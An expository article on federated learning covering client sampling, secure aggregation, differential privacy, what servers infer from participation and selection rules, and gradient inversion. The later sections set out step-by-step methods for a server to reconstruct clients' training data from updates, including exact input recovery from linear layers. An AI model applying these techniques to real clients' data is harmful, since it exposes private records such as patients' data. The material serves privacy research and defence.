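# Client Sampling in Federated Learning and What the Server Can Infer about Participants

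## How a federated training round works and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which merges the updates into an improved shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reviews the production systems that Google, Apple and Meta have since built for phones.

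Usually only a small fraction of the clients train at any moment. Engineers adopted this client sampling to save time and bandwidth, but it also affects privacy, because only the clients that take part in a round send the server an update shaped by their data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. A keyboard model commonly has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word. The nonzero entries of an update therefore show which words the user recently typed.

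### One round of federated averaging

The server begins round $t$ with a model whose weights form a vector $w_t$. From a population of $N$ clients it selects a cohort $S_t$ of $K$ clients, and each of them downloads $w_t$ together with a training program. Client $i$ then trains on its own $n_i$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It splits the examples into small batches, computes for each batch $b$ the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest) and takes a short step the opposite way:

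$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client holds new weights $w_i^t$, and its update is the difference between these and the weights it downloaded, $\Delta_i^t = w_i^t - w_t$. It uploads $\Delta_i^t$ and $n_i$. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the old model:

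$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} n_i \Delta_i^t}{\sum_{i \in S_t} n_i}$$

This repeats for $T$ rounds. McMahan and colleagues named the procedure federated averaging. In its simplest setting, each client takes a single step on all its data, so $\Delta_i^t = -\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ is the client's gradient. A server that knows $\eta$ can recover the gradient exactly by dividing the update by $-\eta$. Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from an update, usually starts from this gradient.

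The averaging formula uses the updates only through two sums. The server has no mathematical need to look at any one client's contribution.

### Why only some clients take part

McMahan and colleagues selected a fraction of the clients purely for efficiency. Beyond a certain number, adding more clients to a round barely sped up training, but each one had to upload an update over a link the paper put at 1 MB/s or less.

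*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system in which a phone checks in only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window, and the server typically selects a few hundred. On average 6% to 10% of those drop out, so the server selects 130% of the number it wants and ignores any that finish late. In one phone population's logs, 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted upload and another 22% finished after the reporting window had closed. $K$ is therefore best read as the number of clients whose updates enter the average.

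Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish "cross-device" learning, on phones and similar hardware, from "cross-silo" learning among organisations. They put a typical phone population at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, and they expect a given phone to contribute to a training task perhaps once. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say that cross-silo learning usually involves at most a hundred organisations. These are almost always online, the server addresses each by name, and each may join every round, so a consortium of twenty hospitals, for example, often has no reason to sample.

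### Three ways of forming a cohort

The textbook method is to draw exactly $K$ of the $N$ clients without replacement, with every group of $K$ equally likely. Each client then takes part in a given round with probability $q = K/N$, called the sampling rate.

Alternatively, the server can select each client independently with probability $q$, or each client can make that random choice itself. Each client's chance of selection is the same as before, but the cohort size now varies around $qN$. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls this Bernoulli sampling and prefers the fixed-size draw for its own system because it guarantees the cohort size. Privacy proofs depend on the exact distribution of the cohort, so a guarantee proved for Bernoulli sampling does not automatically hold for fixed-size draws.

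Deployed phone systems mostly do something else: they take whoever is available. Google's 2019 server did choose at random, but only among the phones connected at that moment, and in a mostly American population the number taking part varied fourfold over a day. A phone that charges every night at home has a far better chance than one that rarely sees Wi-Fi. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, measured the effect for a Japanese keyboard model. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that had been available at some point contributed anything. Uniform draws from the same 35.5 million would have reached about 15 million. The missing phones are a sign that the same devices kept coming back, and that no single $q$ describes everybody's chance. (Some servers depart from randomness on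 purpose and favour clients that are fast or that have a high training loss.)

### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot put new code on the server but can store and analyse all the data that arrive there. A malicious server may also break the protocol. It can alter the model it sends out, and Avent and colleagues point out that it can pack a cohort with fake clients it has created or devices it has compromised.

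An honest-but-curious server draws the cohort at random, as the protocol prescribes, and then looks at the result, whereas a malicious server may not draw the cohort at random.

### Secure aggregation

Since the server needs only sums, clients can hide the individual terms. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of a cohort's updates and nothing further about them. Bonawitz and colleagues built their 2016 protocol on pairwise masks: every two clients in the cohort agree on a random number, one of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $x_i$ is client $i$'s weighted update, rounded to whole numbers, and $m_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share, client $i$ sends

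$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j > i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} m_{ji} \pmod R$$

where "mod $R$" means that the count wraps round to zero at $R$, as a clock does at twelve. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them vanish when the server adds up the messages. *DisAgg* (2026), a recent proposal for a more efficient protocol, still treats this scheme as the canonical one.

For example, three clients have single-number updates of 12, 31 and 25, with $R = 100$. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 41, clients 1 and 3 share 77, and clients 2 and 3 share 58.

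| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 41 + 77 | 130, which wraps to 30 |
| 2 | 31 | − 41 + 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 25 | − 77 − 58 | −110, which wraps to 90 |
| Sum | 68 | 0 | 168, which wraps to 68 |

The server receives 30, 48 and 90 and computes the correct sum, 68, but it cannot recover the individual updates. Updates of 60, 5 and 3, with masks 0, 70 and 43, would have produced the same three messages. Because the masks are uniformly random, every set of updates with that sum is equally likely to have produced them.

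Suppose client 3 loses its connection before sending anything. The other two messages add up to 78, which still includes the masks 77 and 58 that client 3's message would have cancelled. To prepare for dropouts, the clients gave one another encrypted shares of their secrets beforehand, so enough survivors together can help the server rebuild the missing masks and recover 43, the sum of 12 and 31. But if client 3 was only slow and its message, 90, arrives after that, the server can remove the rebuilt masks and read its update, 25. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client also adds a private mask of its own to prevent this. For any given client, the survivors release shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both.

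During the protocol, the server relays the clients' keys and shares and tracks who has dropped out, so it can identify exactly whose updates are in the sum. The sum may cover fewer clients than the cohort. In the early protocol, the server's computation grew with the square of the number of clients, so Google's 2019 system ran the protocol separately on groups of a guaranteed minimum size and then combined the group totals, which the server could see. Later versions handle thousands of clients at once.

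### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation leaves the sum exact, so it can still reveal something about the participants. Differential privacy limits how much by adding enough randomness to training that the outcome would be almost as likely whether or not any one client had taken part.

Let $M$ be the randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that are identical except that one of them includes a certain client's entire dataset and the other does not. $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ client-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

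$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger privacy guarantee. Ignoring $\delta$, a tiny allowance for failure, a client's presence can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by at most a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) contrasts this client-level guarantee with record-level privacy, which protects one example in a client's dataset rather than the client's whole contribution. The usual way to get the client-level guarantee is to clip each update to a maximum length, which limits how far any client can move the sum, and then add Gaussian noise.

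"Output" here means whatever a given observer sees. Daly and colleagues report that by 2024 Google had trained more than thirty language models for its Gboard keyboard with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. (The top of that range permits a factor of nearly 900,000, so the formal guarantee there is weak.) These figures assume that the server adds the noise honestly. The guarantee protects typists against people who receive the model, but not against the server, which sees the sums before adding the noise. Clients can protect themselves against the server as well by each adding a little noise before secure aggregation.

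### Three views of the same training run

How much anyone can infer about a client depends first on which of three views they have.

In plain federated averaging, the server has a list of the clients in each round and the update each one sent. The list may identify a client by a hospital's legal name, or only by a token that lets the server recognise the same phone next week. Federated averaging does not use these identifiers, as McMahan and colleagues noted when they suggested sending updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. But a server that keeps a connection open to each phone has something like an identifier for it, unless somebody takes care to remove that identifier.

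With secure aggregation, the server has the sum of the updates from a known cohort. It can also record which clients took part in each round. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) represents this record as a participation matrix with a row for each round and a column for each client. An entry is 1 if the client took part in that round and 0 if it did not. In the paper, the server has the whole matrix and the sum from every round.

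Someone who receives only the finished model, such as a phone owner who installs the final keyboard, has $w_T$ but no intermediate versions and no record of which clients participated in each round. A server that runs ordinary federated averaging also has every intermediate model, because it computes them itself.

If a server selects one client in ten, a given client has a 10% chance of being in the data before the draw, and the chance remains 10% for an outsider who never learns the result. But the server that made the draw normally knows which clients are in the cohort. Amplification by subsampling, the strengthening of a differential privacy guarantee through random selection, applies only against an observer who does not know who was sampled. In the system that Google now uses for Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data and sealed processors do all the training. Daly and colleagues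 acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the operator can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so they do not claim amplification.

### Two running examples

Two invented systems help to put numbers on all this. Both draw cohorts of fixed size, uniformly and without replacement.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, $N$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cohort size, $K$ | 100 | 1,000 |
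| Sampling rate, $q$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Rounds, $T$ | 200 | 2,000 |

Example A is larger than most consortia of institutions and much smaller than a phone deployment. It is close to what researchers simulate. Jiang and colleagues tested their system with 700 clients and 70 in each round, the same sampling rate as example A. Example B is a modest phone deployment. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports estimated populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million phones for its keyboard tasks. With the 6,500 clients per round that Gboard has used, the sampling rate would be between about 0.0004 and 0.008, a range that includes example B's rate.

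## How often a client is exposed, and what selection itself reveals

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each update separately, together with the name or token of the client that sent it. Sampling changes only how often a given client sends an update, not how much the server can reconstruct from it. A hospital that trains on its records sends the same vector whether the server selected it as one of a hundred or asked every hospital to join.

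### The information gained in one round

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$ and measured in bits, is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) uses it to measure how much gradients reveal about the data used to compute them, and finds that this leakage depends on the model's state and the data distribution.

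Take one round with a given model. Let $D$ be a client's data, $U$ the update it would send, and $B$ a variable that is 1 if the server selects the client and 0 if not. The server's view $V$ consists of $B$ and, when $B = 1$, also $U$. (Other clients' updates add nothing about $D$ if their data are independent of it.) The chain rule for mutual information splits the view into its parts:

$$I(D;V) = I(D;B) + q \cdot I(D;U \mid B=1) + (1-q) \cdot 0$$

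If the selection is independent of the data and of the training, $I(D;B) = 0$ and the condition $B = 1$ makes no difference, so

$$I(D;V) = q \cdot I(D;U)$$

Suppose that an update answers a yes-or-no question on which the server had even odds, such as whether a hospital has treated a certain rare disease. The update then reveals one bit. At $q = 0.1$, a round reveals a tenth of a bit per hospital on average, because one hospital in ten reveals the whole bit and the others reveal nothing. The server knows which hospitals it drew. Multiplying by $q$ gives a client's expected leakage before the draw, but a client that the server has drawn reveals the full bit, exactly as under full participation.

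### Participation counts over a whole run

If the server samples clients uniformly and independently of earlier rounds, selecting each with probability $q$ per round, a client takes part in $qT$ of $T$ rounds on average. The probability that it is never selected is $(1-q)^T$, which is close to $e^{-qT}$ for small $q$.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected participations | 20 | 2 |
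| Probability of never taking part | 0.0000000007 | 0.135 |
| Expected number of clients never seen | practically 0 | 135,000 |
| Rounds until the server has seen half the clients | 7 | 693 |

In example A, the server samples one client in ten each round for 200 rounds, so a client's chance of never being sampled is about 7 in 10 billion. After seven rounds, the server already has an update from more than half the clients. Over the full run, about seven in ten clients participate between 16 and 24 times.

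In Example B, 135,000 clients never take part, while others take part more than twice purely by chance. About 53,000 take part at least five times, and around 46 take part at least ten times.

The effect of repeated participation depends on how much the server learns from a single update. If one update reveals everything the server can learn about a client, later updates add nothing, and the average information gained over the run is $1-(1-q)^T$ times what one update provides. That factor is nearly 100% in example A and 86% in example B, although the sampling rates per round were 10% and 0.1%.

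Averages over clients can make a scheme look much more private than it is. In *Enhancing Federated Learning Privacy with QUBO*, Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues (2025) use an optimisation method to pick the most useful updates. In a simulation with 300 clients and 20 rounds, the method used about 14 updates per round. They count unused clients as protected, so they report about 95% "privacy preservation" per round and 49% over the run, in which 147 clients never contributed to the model. (Random draws of the same size would have left out about 39%.) But the server has to receive all 300 updates each round to choose among them, so by the end it has received 6,000, as many as it would without selection. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a trusted server; they are concerned with curious clients who see the successive models. Even against those clients, the percentages give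 little information about the risk to clients whose updates were used.

Counting per client avoids the problem. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) tracks privacy loss through the sequence of updates each client has submitted. When sampling rates differ, the system's privacy level depends on the client with the highest sampling probability, according to the analysis in *Privacy Amplification for Federated Learning via User Sampling and Wireless Aggregation* (2021).

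### Equal rounds, equal work and equal accuracy

For the same number of rounds, sampling reduces each client's exposure. In example A, full participation for 200 rounds would give the server 200 updates from each client, rather than about 20.

Sampling's advantage disappears when total work is equal. Example A involves 20,000 local training sessions (100 clients in each of 200 rounds), the same number as full participation for 20 rounds, and the average client sends 20 updates in both cases. The work in example B equals two rounds with all million clients. Sampling spreads the same exposure unevenly, so about 135,000 clients never take part and about 323,000 take part more than twice.

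In practice developers train until the model is good enough, so sampling and full participation should be compared at equal accuracy. If full participation needs $T_1$ rounds and sampling at rate $q$ needs $T_q$, sampling lowers the average number of participations only if $T_q < T_1/q$. In example A, this means sampling must need fewer than ten times as many rounds. It often needs far fewer, since adding clients to an already large cohort barely speeds up training, as McMahan and colleagues found. With a very small cohort the benefit is less certain, because noisy averages can slow training.

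Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured a similar effect. They estimated how much information the summed updates carry about one client's data, and compared federated averaging with a version in which each client computes only one gradient per round. The one-gradient version leaked less in each round but learned more slowly. By the time it reached 85% accuracy on handwritten digits, it had leaked 0.11% of the information in a client's dataset, against 0.058% for federated averaging. The experiment varied the amount of local work, not the cohort size, but any change that slows training likewise adds rounds in which information can leak. Elkordy and colleagues still recommend client sampling to reduce how often each client takes part.

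### What availability reveals

The identity above needs a selection that has nothing to do with the client. When it does have something to do with the client, $I(D;B)$ is no longer zero, and the server learns something from the participation list alone, even about clients that stay away. (Here $D$ has to include the client's habits as well as its training data.)

A yes-or-no participation entry carries at most one bit, and less if participation is rare. The maximum per round is 0.47 bits at $q = 0.1$ and 0.011 bits at $q = 0.001$. Even at $q = 0.001$, the 2,000 rounds of example B allow up to 23 bits in total, and fewer than five are enough to identify one of 24 time zones.

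Phones train when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so when a phone is available depends on its owner's daily routine. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues describe availability as a daily cycle whose timing and shape vary with demographics and geography. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) uses a week of records from 136,000 phone users, in which the number of available phones peaks at night and up to 70% are available for less than ten minutes.

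Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, drew inferences of this kind from Google's own training runs. They trained a model for search suggestions on phones set to American or Canadian English. Most rounds finished around midnight Pacific time. Many of the phones that trained during the American day were in and around India, where it was evening and where phones often come with American English as the default. Yang and colleagues added that a phone charging at midday may be an older one with a weak battery. They were explaining patterns across the whole population, but a server that can recognise a phone from one round to the next can infer similar things about its owner.

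Sampling does little to hide that a phone is available, because the phone checks in before the server decides whether to use it. The server can infer more from the eligibility rules if it has them, because every phone in the cohort meets them. *FLINT* (2023), which describes a platform for planning federated training, lists battery level, operating system version, account age, account reputation and time of last participation among the possible conditions.

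Removing the tokens makes such a record harder to build, but the updates themselves may identify their senders. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) studies how a server can attribute updates to particular vehicles, and cites earlier work in which simple classifiers could distinguish the gradients of clients whose data differed.

Availability also determines which clients are exposed. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a trace of 1,000 phones, of which 213 were available less than 5% of the time and over 60% were available less than half the time. Bonawitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. In the Japanese keyboard run that Daly and colleagues measured, the phones that contributed did so 2.3 times on average, whereas uniform sampling would have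 reached more phones, about 1.3 times each.

A server can limit how often a client takes part without controlling when that client is available. In the system of Yang and colleagues, each phone had to wait a minimum time before checking in again. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) formalises a similar rule, in which a client's participations must be at least a set number of rounds apart. With a gap of 500 rounds in example B, no client could take part more than four times, whereas an average would not limit any individual client's participation.

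### Selection by loss, update norm or speed

Many researchers have proposed selecting the most useful clients instead of drawing them at random. The server needs information about clients to do this, and *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a trade-off between the benefits of selection and the privacy clients lose.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, give one of the best-known rules. Their server prefers clients whose data the model still predicts badly, provided they are not too slow. If client $i$ has $n_i$ examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{n_i}$ and takes time $t_i$ to finish, while the developer would like a round to last $\tau$, its score is

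$$\text{score}_i = n_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \ell_k^2} \; \times \; \left(\frac{\tau}{t_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The speed factor applies only to clients slower than $\tau$; for all others it is 1. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which sets the severity of the penalty. A client with 100 examples and a loss of 2 on each scores 200 if it finishes in time. If it takes 90 seconds when the developer wanted 60, and $\alpha = 2$, the score falls to 89.

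The server fills most places by sampling high-scoring clients with probability proportional to their scores, and reserves some for clients it has not yet tried. It raises the scores of clients it has not selected for a long time, and drops a client after a set number of selections. In tests by Lai and colleagues, this method reached the target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than random selection.

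From the rule's inputs, the server learns how much data a client has, how badly the current model fits it and how fast the device is. Only the loss is new, since the server already knows $n_i$ from federated averaging and can time the replies itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that the server has to trust the loss the client reports. A high loss marks a client as unusual. In the search-suggestion model of Yang and colleagues, for example, the average loss rose during the American day, when the phones in and around India were training. The rule would select such clients more often, so those who differ most from the majority would also send the most updates.

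Lai and colleagues defend the rule by noting that real deployments often collect training loss anyway, and that a client reports only one total, which does not expose the loss on any single example. A client with 10 examples at a loss of 6 and 90 at 0.5 scores 196, almost the same as the client above with a loss of 2 throughout. A client can also delay its reply to hide its exact speed, or add noise to its total, and the method still worked well with added noise in their tests. These measures limit what the server can infer. But the Gboard phones uploaded their loss anonymously, whereas this server has to store each client's loss under that client's identifier in order to choose it again.

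Another approach selects clients by the norm, or length, of their updates. In the scheme of Chen, Horváth and Richtárik (2020), in *Optimal Client Sampling for Federated Learning*, every available client computes an update and reports its weighted norm $u_i$, and then sends the update itself with probability

$$p_i = \frac{K u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

as long as none of these values exceeds 1. Here sampling reduces the number of updates the server receives, but not the number of norms: every client reports one in every round. Chen and colleagues say themselves that inspecting individual norms violates the privacy requirements of federated learning, and offer an approximate version in which the server sees only sums and each client works out its own probability. Even then, participation remains a clue. A client whose norm is four times as large is four times as likely to send its update, so seeing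 it take part multiplies the odds in favour of the larger norm by four.

In *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning via Optimal Client Sampling* (2020), a client sends its weights only if the norm of its update exceeds a threshold that the server sets. This decision is not random, so if an available client sends nothing, the server can infer that the client's update norm was below the threshold.

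Some selection rules depend more directly on clients' data. *Optimizing Federated Learning by Entropy-Based Client Selection* (2024) has each client send the server a count of its examples in every category, which for a hospital could be the number of patients with each diagnosis. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) avoids this extra message by using the last layer of the client's update to estimate how evenly its examples are spread over the categories. The paper argues that the server cannot solve for the exact proportions, but the server may still be able to estimate them well. In *FedGeo* (2023), which predicts where people will go next, the chance of selection depends on how varied a person's past movements were, so a record of who takes part often also roughly shows who moves around most.

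*Securing Secure Aggregation*, by So and colleagues, shows that a history of participation can help a server separate individual clients' updates from the sums it receives under secure aggregation. A malicious server could also use a scoring rule as a pretext for picking its target.

### Selection by privacy preference

Several recent schemes let each client choose its own privacy budget, the limit $\varepsilon$ on what its updates may reveal. Clients with a strict budget add more noise, which makes their updates less useful, so the server samples them less often. This suits these clients in one respect, since they send fewer updates.

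In a 2025 paper on client-level privacy, Xu and colleagues group clients by privacy budget and calculate the best sampling rate for each group. They obtained these rates in an experiment with 6,000 clients, 50 rounds and an overall rate of 2%. The last two columns are calculated from the rates using the formulas above.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Sampling rate | Expected participations | Chance of never taking part |
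|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69% | 0.35 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 1.89% | 0.95 | 39% |
| 3.0 | 3.42% | 1.71 | 18% |

The server needs to know each client's group to run this scheme, and anyone else who sees the participation lists can make a good guess from how often each client appears. About 24% of clients in the loosest group take part three or more times, compared with 0.5% in the strictest, so a client in the loosest group is nearly fifty times as likely to take part that often.

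Yuan and Wang (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning*, tie the two together exactly. If $\rho_i$ is client $i$'s budget, on a scale where larger again means less noise, its sampling probability in a single draw is

$$x_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Three clients with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2.5 have selection probabilities of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, in proportion to their budgets. The server also pays selected clients in proportion to their budgets. A client that accepts weaker privacy is therefore selected more often and earns more per round, and both its selection frequency and its payments reveal its budget.

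Whether this matters depends on why people choose their budgets. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) illustrate the need for personal budgets with a patient who picks a strict one because of a sensitive condition. They assume an honest-but-curious server and give it every client's budget so that it can set the selection probabilities. In their example, the server could take a strict budget as a hint of illness before the patient sends any updates. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it adds noise to the updates but not to the budget itself. Coarse budget groups help somewhat, since knowing which of three groups a client belongs to reveals at most 1.6 bits, while a freely chosen number may be close to unique.

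A server can take privacy into account when selecting clients without asking about their preferences. *PAUSE* (Peleg, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives every client the same total privacy budget and divides it into ever smaller portions. With one choice of parameters, a client may use half the total on its first participation, a quarter on its second and an eighth on its third, so the noise grows each time and the total is never exceeded, however long training lasts. The server favours clients that have taken part less often, respond quickly and have contributed little relative to the size of their datasets. This selection rule requires no new disclosure, because in plain federated averaging the server can already count participations, time replies and read dataset sizes.

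## Reconstructing data from a sampled client's update

In plain federated averaging, the server knows almost everything that went into a selected client's update. The server sent out the starting weights and usually set the loss function, learning rate, batch size and number of local steps, so it lacks only the training examples. Gradient inversion searches for examples that would have produced the same update.

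### The search, step by step

Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier and takes a single step on one image. The server divides the update by $-\eta$ to obtain the hospital's gradient, $g^*$. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, set out the usual procedure from there:

1. Infer the label from the gradient of the model's last layer.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
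3. Compute the gradient that this image, with its label, would produce in the model the hospital received.
4. Measure the distance between that gradient and $g^*$.
5. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and return to step 3.

The server can often work out the label without a search. For a single example and the usual classification loss, the gradient at the output for class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that class and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, this gradient is negative only for the true class. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. For batches, the server has to estimate the labels, but the estimates can be accurate.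 In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) inferred every label correctly in batches of 32 photographs and 92% of them in batches of 128.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They minimised the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two gradients, assumed nothing about what a real image looks like, and succeeded on small networks. A year later, in *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues made two changes that most later attacks kept. They compared only the directions of the gradients, which *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) describes as separating direction from magnitude, and they added a prior, a term that favours natural-looking images. If $g(x)$ is the gradient that a candidate image $x$ would produce, the server looks for

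$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left[ 1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g^* \rVert} \right] + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The bracket is zero when the two gradients point the same way. $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for noise and small for photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike. A larger weight $\lambda$ pushes the search towards smoother images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues observe in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that this core of the attack has hardly changed since.

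### A case with an exact answer

For one kind of layer the server can skip the search. A linear layer (also called fully connected) multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$, so its $j$-th output is $z_j = W_j x + b_j$, where $W_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W$. By the chain rule, a single example gives the gradients

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} \, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}$$

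The weight gradient is the input $x$ multiplied by the bias gradient, which is a single number. If that number is not zero, dividing the weight gradient by it gives $x$ exactly.

For example, let the input be $(3, 1, 4)$ and $\partial \ell / \partial z_j = 0.5$. The client's gradient then contains the row $(1.5, 0.5, 2)$ and the bias entry $0.5$, and dividing the row by the bias entry gives $(3, 1, 4)$. After one step with $\eta = 0.1$, the update contains the row $(-0.15, -0.05, -0.2)$ and the bias entry $-0.05$, which have the same ratio, so the server does not need the learning rate to recover the input.

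Suppose the batch also contains a second example, with input $(1, 5, 2)$ and $\partial \ell / \partial z_j = 0.25$. The gradients add up, and the same division gives roughly $(2.3, 2.3, 3.3)$, a mixture that matches neither input. However, many networks set an output to zero when its value is negative. If the second example makes output $j$ negative, it contributes nothing to that row, and the server again recovers the first input exactly. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a natural leak in such layers that inspired early attacks.

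If the linear layer comes first in the network, its input is the raw data, as is often the case when a model takes a table of patient measurements. Most image models begin with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, so the server can recover only processed features from a later linear layer. The server then has to search for the original image.

### What matters instead of the sampling rate

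Neither the objective nor the division contains $N$, $K$ or $q$. The server computes $g(x)$ from the model it sent out, and $g^*$ comes from one client, so sampling protects a client from inversion only in rounds when that client is not selected.

Other choices affect the outcome a great deal. Researchers mostly measure it by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}$,

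$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

so a typical pixel is off by about 10% of the full range at 20 dB and by 32% at 10 dB. A second measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

A larger batch gives the server more unknowns to solve for from the same number of equations. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a small network with about 50,000 parameters and a batch of 128 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the server would have to determine 393,216 pixel values from about 50,000 gradient entries. Larger networks reverse that ratio. Fan and colleagues count 4.9 million parameters in a ten-layer network, 48 times the number of pixels in a batch of 128 small greyscale images. Reconstruction can fail even when there are enough equations. In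 experiments by Valadi and colleagues, adding a second photograph to the batch turned a partly recognisable reconstruction into noise.

Details of the network's architecture can determine whether reconstruction succeeds. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance. During normal training, the layer computes these from the current batch, so the gradient depends on the images in a complicated way. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of an 18-layer network with the same depth and width. They could recover recognisable content from batches of 16 images when the normalisation came before each convolution, but not when it came after. The second version also became vulnerable when the client used fixed averages instead of the current batch's statistics.

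A client that uses batch normalisation may also return running averages of its batch statistics, from which the server can calculate the current batch's statistics. The usual rule keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the current batch's value, and the server knows the old average because it sent it. If it sent a mean of 2.0 and received 2.3, the batch's mean was $10 \times 2.3 - 9 \times 2.0 = 5$. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation, which is exact for one local step, and added to the objective a penalty that grows as a candidate image's statistics move away from the batch's.

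Inversion generally gets harder as training continues, because a model that already fits the data produces small gradients. Li and colleagues recorded gradients about a hundred times smaller after 100 passes over the data than after the first. With an older attack, their reconstructions reached 18 dB on an untrained network, 14 dB after 20 passes and 8 dB after 40. Starting from a pretrained model has a similar but weaker effect, lowering the first-round score from 19.6 to 17.7 dB in tests by Fan and colleagues. Difficulty also varies within the earliest rounds. Zhu, Yang and colleagues found in *Cracking Federated Privacy* that existing attacks are sensitive to how the developer initialised the model, mainly because this changes how many gradient entries are zero.

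The server may also have a prior for what the data should look like. Total variation is a weak prior that suits almost any photograph. A generative model trained on similar images is a stronger one, because it lets the server search among plausible images instead of all possible arrangements of pixels. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reviews several such methods and notes that training a model to invert gradients requires an auxiliary dataset. This is a serious limitation, since a hospital consortium's server, for example, might have no comparable scans.

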